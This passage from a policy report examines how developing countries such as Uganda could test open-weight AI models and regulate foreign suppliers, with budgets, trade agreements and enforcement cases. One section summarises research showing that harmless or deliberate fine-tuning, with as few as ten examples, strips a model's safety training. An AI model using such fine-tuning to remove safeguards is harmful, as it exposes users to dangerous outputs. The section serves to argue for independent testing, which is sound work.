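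Some of these findings apply to Uganda better than others. GLM-5.2's ability to exploit software is the same wherever it runs, so Ugandan banks can use those results directly. The safeguard results apply less well, because CAISI warns that the same tests might come out differently through Z.ai's own API, and anyone who hosts the weights can remove the safeguards. The report has no section on other languages or on censorship, and its agent tests used simulated emails, calendars and documents rather than the phone calls or text messages that a Ugandan service would rely on.

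Luganda falls outside CAISI's job, which is to test for risks to American national security and assess adversaries' systems, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name. CAISI also represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Other governments' testers have similar priorities. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out computer attacks, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, eleven weeks after the model's release. It found that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double that of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan's test is encouraging for smaller countries in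 one respect, because a third government examined a Chinese model it had no part in making. But the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, lists only English and Chinese as its languages, and Luganda speakers will have to find test results elsewhere.

### Why every derivative needs its own tests

Even a perfect report on GLM-5.2 or Qwen would not show how a version fine-tuned in Uganda behaves. Near the end of training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it on examples, and further fine-tuning changes the same weights. If a team fine-tunes the model on 5,000 questions from farmers paired with helpful answers, every example rewards answering. The model can then become less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if nobody intended that.

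Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2024 that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on a standard set of harmless instructions and gave it 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, or from about one answer to 53. Gomes cites the same study's finding that a deliberate attacker could compromise a model's safety training with only ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The researchers did that to a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, so keeping weights secret does not prevent it.

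Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy, as AI Singapore found when its smaller model got worse at general knowledge in Malay. The Ugandan ministry would therefore need to repeat its tests after every round of training, and again if it compressed the model to fit a cheaper machine. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed format and checked that the compression had not significantly reduced its performance.

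Nobody could test every derivative. At one model a day, one person would need about 600 years of working days to test the roughly 151,000 models that Hugging Face counts as derived from Qwen. Most of those models have hardly any users, however, and a government could start with the few that its own hospitals, schools and courts run. The team that fine-tunes a model is best placed to run the first tests because it already has speakers of the language. It also wants its model to look good, which is a reason to have a second set of testers.

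### Public testing bodies in five countries

Singapore has the strongest public testing body of the five. In May 2024 the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received S$50 million in 2022, its AI Safety Institute. Besides leading the joint language exercise, Singapore organised a contest in late 2024 in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in four models, including SEA-LION and Claude. Both projects covered languages that American testers mostly ignore, and both published their results.

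India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with universities and other partners doing the work rather than one central laboratory. The national AI programme approved in 2024 set aside 103.7 billion rupees over five years, but only 204.6 million of that, or 0.2%, was for safe and trusted AI. BharatGen's award for building models was 48 times the safety allocation. The first safety projects mostly develop research tools, such as ones for reducing bias or auditing algorithms. These are useful, but a hospital choosing between Qwen and Sarvam needs test results for both models.

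Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, although it had no institute of its own at the time. Membership let Kenyans take part in the joint testing exercise and got Swahili included among the languages tested, a worthwhile result for a few people's work. But the members decide together what to test, so Kenya would need its own staff to test a model in Kikuyu or for a particular hospital.

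Brazil's 2024 national AI plan proposed about R$23 billion over several years, including R$103 million for all regulation and governance. That is less than 0.5% of the total, but it is still around $20 million, which would be enough for a serious testing programme if testing got a reasonable share. Chile relies more on CENIA, which has the engineers and regional text needed for testing. CENIA also developed Latam-GPT, so it would have a conflict of interest if it compared that model with foreign ones.

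Uganda is in a weaker position than any of the five. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies as of July 2025, and Uganda is not among them. However, having a strategy doesn't give a country the ability to test models, and Sunbird AI and Makerere University in Uganda have already compared models in 31 languages. Their experience is probably more useful to the health ministry than a strategy would be.

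### What a small team would cost

A modest team could test the models on the budget of a small research project. The illustrative figures below assume eight staff at $30,000 a year each, ten models a year, each as large as Kimi K3, and five local languages. The salary is well above the $1,000 a month assumed for the insurer's engineer because the team has to keep people whom foreign companies would like to hire.

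| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Eight people | $240,000 |
| Computing power | 16 rented chips for a week per model, at $3 a chip-hour | $81,000 |
| New test questions | 10,000, at $10 each to write and check | $100,000 |
| Reading answers | 1,000 per language and model, two readers, three minutes each, at $5 an hour | $25,000 |
| Total | | $446,000 |

Nogueira's lowest estimate for pretraining a frontier model, $100 million, would pay for this team for more than 220 years. The money for his cheaper programme to train Brazilian teams would cover almost 120 years. Even Latam-GPT cost more than the team would in a year. India's safety budget is about $455,000 a year, enough to fund one such team for a country with more than 20 official languages.

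Computing is less than a fifth of the total cost. Most models that a clinic would use are far smaller than K3 and need only one chip, so a university without AI chips could do most of this work with rented ones. The rest of the money goes to people and questions, and cheaper chips will not reduce those costs much. The questions stay useful as long as the team keeps some private, so testing a new Luganda model in the second year would cost less than the first year's test.

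The team could not match the British institute, which has around £66 million a year, and should not try. It has little reason to repeat CAISI's work on software exploits when it can read the report. It would do better to test what foreign governments leave out, such as whether a model gives a Luganda speaker the right dose. Finding the eight people is a more serious obstacle. Okolo and Raji report that many universities in poorer countries lack specialised teachers and up-to-date courses in AI, and an engineer good enough to find faults in models could earn more by building them.

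## What power regulators have over foreign models

Suppose testers in Kampala find that a model gives Luganda speakers the wrong dose of a common medicine. If a foreign company runs the model on its own servers, Uganda's government can order the company to fix the error, and can block the service if the company refuses. If a Ugandan clinic downloaded the weights, the government can give orders only to the clinic, because the developer has no staff, revenue or servers in the country and may not know that the clinic exists.

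### Six sources of leverage

| Source | Supplier sells through an app or API | Supplier has only published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the market | Internet providers and app stores can block the service | Providers can block the download site, but existing copies keep working |
| Local office or assets | Courts can fine the company and seize its money | Courts have nothing to seize |
| Public procurement | Ministries can demand test results and notice before withdrawal | Ministries can set terms only for the local firm that installs the model |
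| Tariffs and taxes | Governments can tax subscriptions and API payments | A 25% tax on a free download raises nothing |
| Data rules | Regulators can forbid sending patient records abroad | Records stay with the clinic, which must protect them |
| Hosting in the country | Officials can license and inspect the supplier's data centre | Officials can license and inspect local hosts |

Nearly every duty in the right-hand column falls on someone local. Blocking Hugging Face, the download site, would hurt local people too, since Sunbird AI publishes its Ugandan models there.

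Most developers that publish weights also sell something, however, and a government can act against that business. Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek about its chatbot in January 2025. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but any Italian firm could still download R1's weights. South Korea had more success, as DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025 and restored them in April after changing its privacy terms. South Korea's action did not restrict access to the weights either.

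Laws that regulate AI users therefore matter more than they would for most imports. Okolo and Raji describe a Nigerian bill that would make both users and developers accountable for what an AI system does. If a Nigerian insurer's copy of Qwen rejected valid claims, the insurer would be accountable, but regulators could not enforce the law against Alibaba. A Kenyan bill would add licensing requirements.

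Such duties can be expensive for small firms. If a law required every firm that uses AI in medicine or legal work to pay $20,000 for a test, it would add 80% to what JibuDocs spent on its product. If 100 firms ran the same Qwen model, they would pay $2 million in total for largely the same test. A public team like the eight-person one costed earlier could test the base model for everyone. If each firm then spent $5,000 testing only its own changes, the total would be $946,000, including the team's whole annual budget, and the team could test nine other models that year. Without such an arrangement, a foreign chatbot provider with no local office might escape the law while its local competitors paid to obey it.

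### What companies did when governments acted

Fines alone are a weak threat in many countries. Kenya's data protection law caps them at 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of a company's turnover, whichever is lower. Governments that succeeded usually had other leverage.

Brazil used several kinds of leverage against X, Elon Musk's social network. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office rather than obey a Supreme Court justice's orders to remove certain accounts. When X then failed to name a legal representative in the country, the justice ordered internet providers to block it. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet business, and took about R$18 million from the two companies towards X's fines. Meanwhile the rival network Bluesky gained more than two million users, and X gave in after 39 days.

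| Country (population) | Target and action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil (about 210 million) | X, blocked in 2024 | X named a representative, removed the accounts and paid R$28.6 million |
| Brazil | Meta, told in 2024 to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts | Meta stopped, then resumed after agreeing to inform users and let them object |
| Nigeria (about 230 million) | Meta, fined $220 million in 2024 over WhatsApp's data practices | Meta raised the possibility of leaving but stayed |
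| Indonesia (about 280 million) | Grok, Musk's chatbot, blocked for three weeks in 2026 over sexualised fake images | X promised safeguards |
| Malaysia (about 35 million) | Grok, blocked for 12 days in 2026 | X added safeguards |
| Nepal (about 30 million) | TikTok, blocked for nine months from 2023 | TikTok agreed to cooperate with the authorities |
| Nepal | 26 social media platforms, blocked in 2025 for not registering | The government lifted the block within days, after deadly protests |

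Market size explains part of this record. A company will usually comply if it earns more in a country than compliance costs. Suppose a chatbot makes $2 a year from each user, and complying with a government's demands would cost its owner $3 million a year. The owner would comply in a country with 50 million users, where it makes $100 million a year, but leave a country with 500,000 users, where it makes $1 million.

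But Malaysia is a small market, and it got what it wanted from X. The change was easy to make, and British and Californian authorities opened investigations of Grok in the same week, so Malaysia may deserve little of the credit. TikTok's agreement with Nepal is harder to explain by market size or foreign pressure. Nepal's later block failed because it cut people off from 26 services they used every day, which made them angry at the government. A ban on a popular AI service would carry a similar risk, and would also break products that local firms had built on its API.

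The Brazilian order against Meta's AI training carried a fine of R$50,000 a day, or under $4 million a year, which is trivial to Meta. The regulator probably succeeded because Meta wanted Brazilian data and needed the regulator's consent to use it. But the order could not remove Brazilian posts from any Llama model that people had already downloaded. xAI had also published the weights of older Grok models, and the blocks on Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia did not affect those copies.

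### The end of the WTO's moratorium

Until 2026, World Trade Organization members had a political commitment not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions". They first made it in 1998 and renewed it roughly every two years. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026), a report for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, explains that the commitment was soft law, so nobody could bring a WTO case over a breach.

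The commitment expired at the end of March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, could not agree on an extension. In *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (USTR, 2026), the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. In Jose's more even account, Brazil and Turkey wanted the usual two years, the United States wanted nearly five, and neither side moved far enough. Turkey said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council met in October without reaching a decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

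Sixty-seven WTO members have since agreed to apply an e-commerce agreement that permanently bars such duties among them, and 23 promised in May not to charge each other. The 67 have failed to get their agreement recognised as part of WTO law. The United States wants a permanent ban on duties, but in October it criticised the WTO's director-general for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, as Ungphakorn (2026) reports in *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'*.

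A country outside these groups may now put a tariff on AI services, unless it has promised not to in another trade agreement, but it would have trouble collecting the tariff. Customs officers would need to know when an API answer entered the country, what it was worth and where it came from, and the origin is harder to trace when a start-up buys a foreign model through a host in a third country. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created a tariff category for software sent electronically, and it set the rate at zero. The practical alternative is an ordinary sales tax on all AI subscriptions, foreign and local, which the moratorium never prevented.

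That tax would raise money but would not protect a local developer. According to Jose, some developing countries want customs duties because they can't afford the subsidies that richer governments use. Their argument has some force, since South Korea's government needed money to pay for its tax breaks and cheap loans. The argument against duties is that they raise costs for every business that uses digital services, as did the tariff on models that cut an app maker's value added by 17%.

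WTO rules on services also generally require a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own in any sector it has agreed to open, subject to the exceptions it negotiated. Many developing countries have opened few sectors to services supplied from abroad, which leaves them more freedom. A rule that every medical chatbot must pass a Luganda test is much easier to defend than one that tests only foreign chatbots.

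### What Indonesia and Malaysia promised Washington

In 2025 President Trump set high tariffs on most countries and offered lower ones to governments that signed bilateral agreements. Malaysia signed in October 2025 and Indonesia in February 2026.

The digital terms are nearly identical. In the *Indonesia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), Indonesia promises not to impose "digital services taxes, or similar taxes, that discriminate against U.S. companies", though it may still charge ordinary taxes on digital services. It also promises to support a permanent WTO moratorium "immediately and without conditions", although in 2022 it threatened to block a renewal. Wong (2025) notes in *Malaysia-US Trade Deal* that American technology companies would also be exempt from contributing to Malaysia's universal service fund for telecoms, and asks what this means for local companies.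 If local companies still have to pay, the exemption gives the imports an advantage.

Neither government may require an American company to hand over "source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, by the American campaign group Public Citizen, says this weakens AI oversight by stopping Indonesian regulators from reviewing algorithms as a condition of market access. That is true of routine inspection before a product goes on sale, but the clause does not cover government procurement, and a regulator can still demand source code for a specific investigation. Indonesia's health ministry could insist on inspecting a chatbot it was buying itself, but could not make inspection a general condition for selling chatbots to private clinics. Testing a chatbot's answers requires no source code, so the clause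 does not affect most of a test team's work.

The terms on export controls may restrict Malaysia's and Indonesia's choice of AI suppliers most. The *Malaysia–United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States", and Indonesia's agreement requires it to "align with U.S. export controls". Both countries must also stop their companies from undermining those controls. If Washington restricted the sale of a certain kind of chip or model, Malaysian companies could not step in to supply it.

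Indonesia also gave up a tool it had recently used successfully when it exempted American companies and goods from its local-content rules in the 2026 agreement. It had banned sales of the iPhone 16 in October 2024 because Apple had not met those rules. Apple first offered to invest about $10 million and eventually agreed to invest hundreds of millions.

A government can have strong financial reasons to accept such terms. Indonesia exported $31 billion of goods to the United States in 2025. The 32% tariff originally threatened would have cost up to $4 billion a year more than the agreed 19%, leaving aside exempt goods and lost sales. If American digital companies earned $5 billion a year in Indonesia, a 3% tax on that revenue would raise $150 million. A government would have to value control over digital companies very highly to reject the terms.

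Yet neither agreement seems to have taken effect. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the deals were based on. Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called Indonesia's agreement "proposed" in October. Malaysia never ratified its agreement, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, and in March its trade minister declared it "null and void". CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* reports that the government withdrew that statement the next day, then confirmed it the day after.

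The unratified agreement still puts pressure on Malaysia. In November the United States proposed new tariffs of up to 18% under a different law. The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026) reports that an existing 10% tariff could bring the total to 28%. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Washington may raise the 18% figure to 25% if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, while Malaysia cites the agreement to argue for a ceiling of 19%. A Malaysian official drafting an AI law therefore has to consider how Washington will judge it.

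### Two suppliers, two sets of conditions

China's competing offer gives governments some room to bargain. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Malaysia. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes it as part of Beijing's effort to write the rules for AI as well as supply the models. Two of the governments that had signed Washington's terms joined WAICO within a year. The terms probably don't forbid this, because they concern new trade agreements that threaten "essential U.S. interests", and WAICO membership isn't obviously a trade agreement.

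The benefits to members are still vague. China plans to offer about 5,000 training places through several international forums. One of these, the African Union, has 55 members, so equal shares would give each country fewer than 100 places. At the BRICS summit in September, President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community that would cooperate on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China's AI push to the Global South* (2026). Developers can already download Chinese models without joining. The community would add more if it let outsiders help decide how the next model is trained, for instance how it divides Khmer or Tamil into tokens.

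In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with help from federal lenders. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, and every package must comply with US export controls. The financing could help a country that has no cloud region that offers AI chips. But if a package's terms discourage customers from running Chinese models on the same machines, the country could have fewer models to choose from later.

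Rivalry between American and Chinese suppliers helps governments most where switching is easy. A ministry that can move from Qwen to Gemma in three months hardly needs to negotiate. For data centres, Ethiopia's split telecom contracts suggest that a second bidder improves the terms, but both bidders now attach political conditions, as Malaysia found when it retracted its DeepSeek announcement. China's conditions are less explicit, though the extra help with exports that Beijing has promised is only for WAICO members.

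### Bargaining as a group

Small countries could gain leverage by acting together. Ten countries with 500,000 chatbot users each would together be worth $10 million a year to the company in the earlier example, so it would be worth spending $3 million to comply with one common set of rules. If each country wrote its own rules and each set cost $3 million to meet, complying would not be worth the expense.

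The fight over the WTO moratorium is a useful precedent. In 2022 India, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and South Africa threatened to block its renewal. Ministers renewed it, but for the first time they agreed on a date when it would lapse unless they renewed it again. In 2024 they set a firmer date, which is why the moratorium expired when the Yaoundé talks failed. By then the five countries no longer shared a position. India and South Africa were willing to accept a compromise, and Indonesia had promised the United States that it would support a permanent ban.

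The group had power because WTO decisions need consensus, so each member could block one. Countries that buy AI have no such veto, and a supplier can offer a better deal to whichever country leaves the group first. Regional bodies have only begun to deal with this. The African Union's AI strategy is not binding. Eleven Southeast Asian countries were due to sign a digital economy agreement on 14 November, according to Antara News' *Indonesia to sign ASEAN digital economy pact on Nov. 14 in Manila* (2026). Malaysia has a reason to prefer such regional deals. Its agreement with Washington would extend to Americans any commitment on services that Malaysia makes to another country, except those made in regional agreements.

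Joint purchasing has worked better in medicine. Since 1979 the Pan American Health Organization has pooled vaccine orders from Latin America and the Caribbean, and more than 40 countries and territories now take part. Manufacturers charge them all the same price, so Honduras pays the same for a dose as far larger buyers do. Countries stay because they would usually pay more if they left.

A similar scheme for AI could buy API access or rented chips, and require test results in regional languages and six months' notice before a model is withdrawn. It could not negotiate the price of free weights, but it could pool text and recordings like those Sunbird AI and AI Singapore collected, and offer them to developers that agreed to handle its members' languages properly in the next model.
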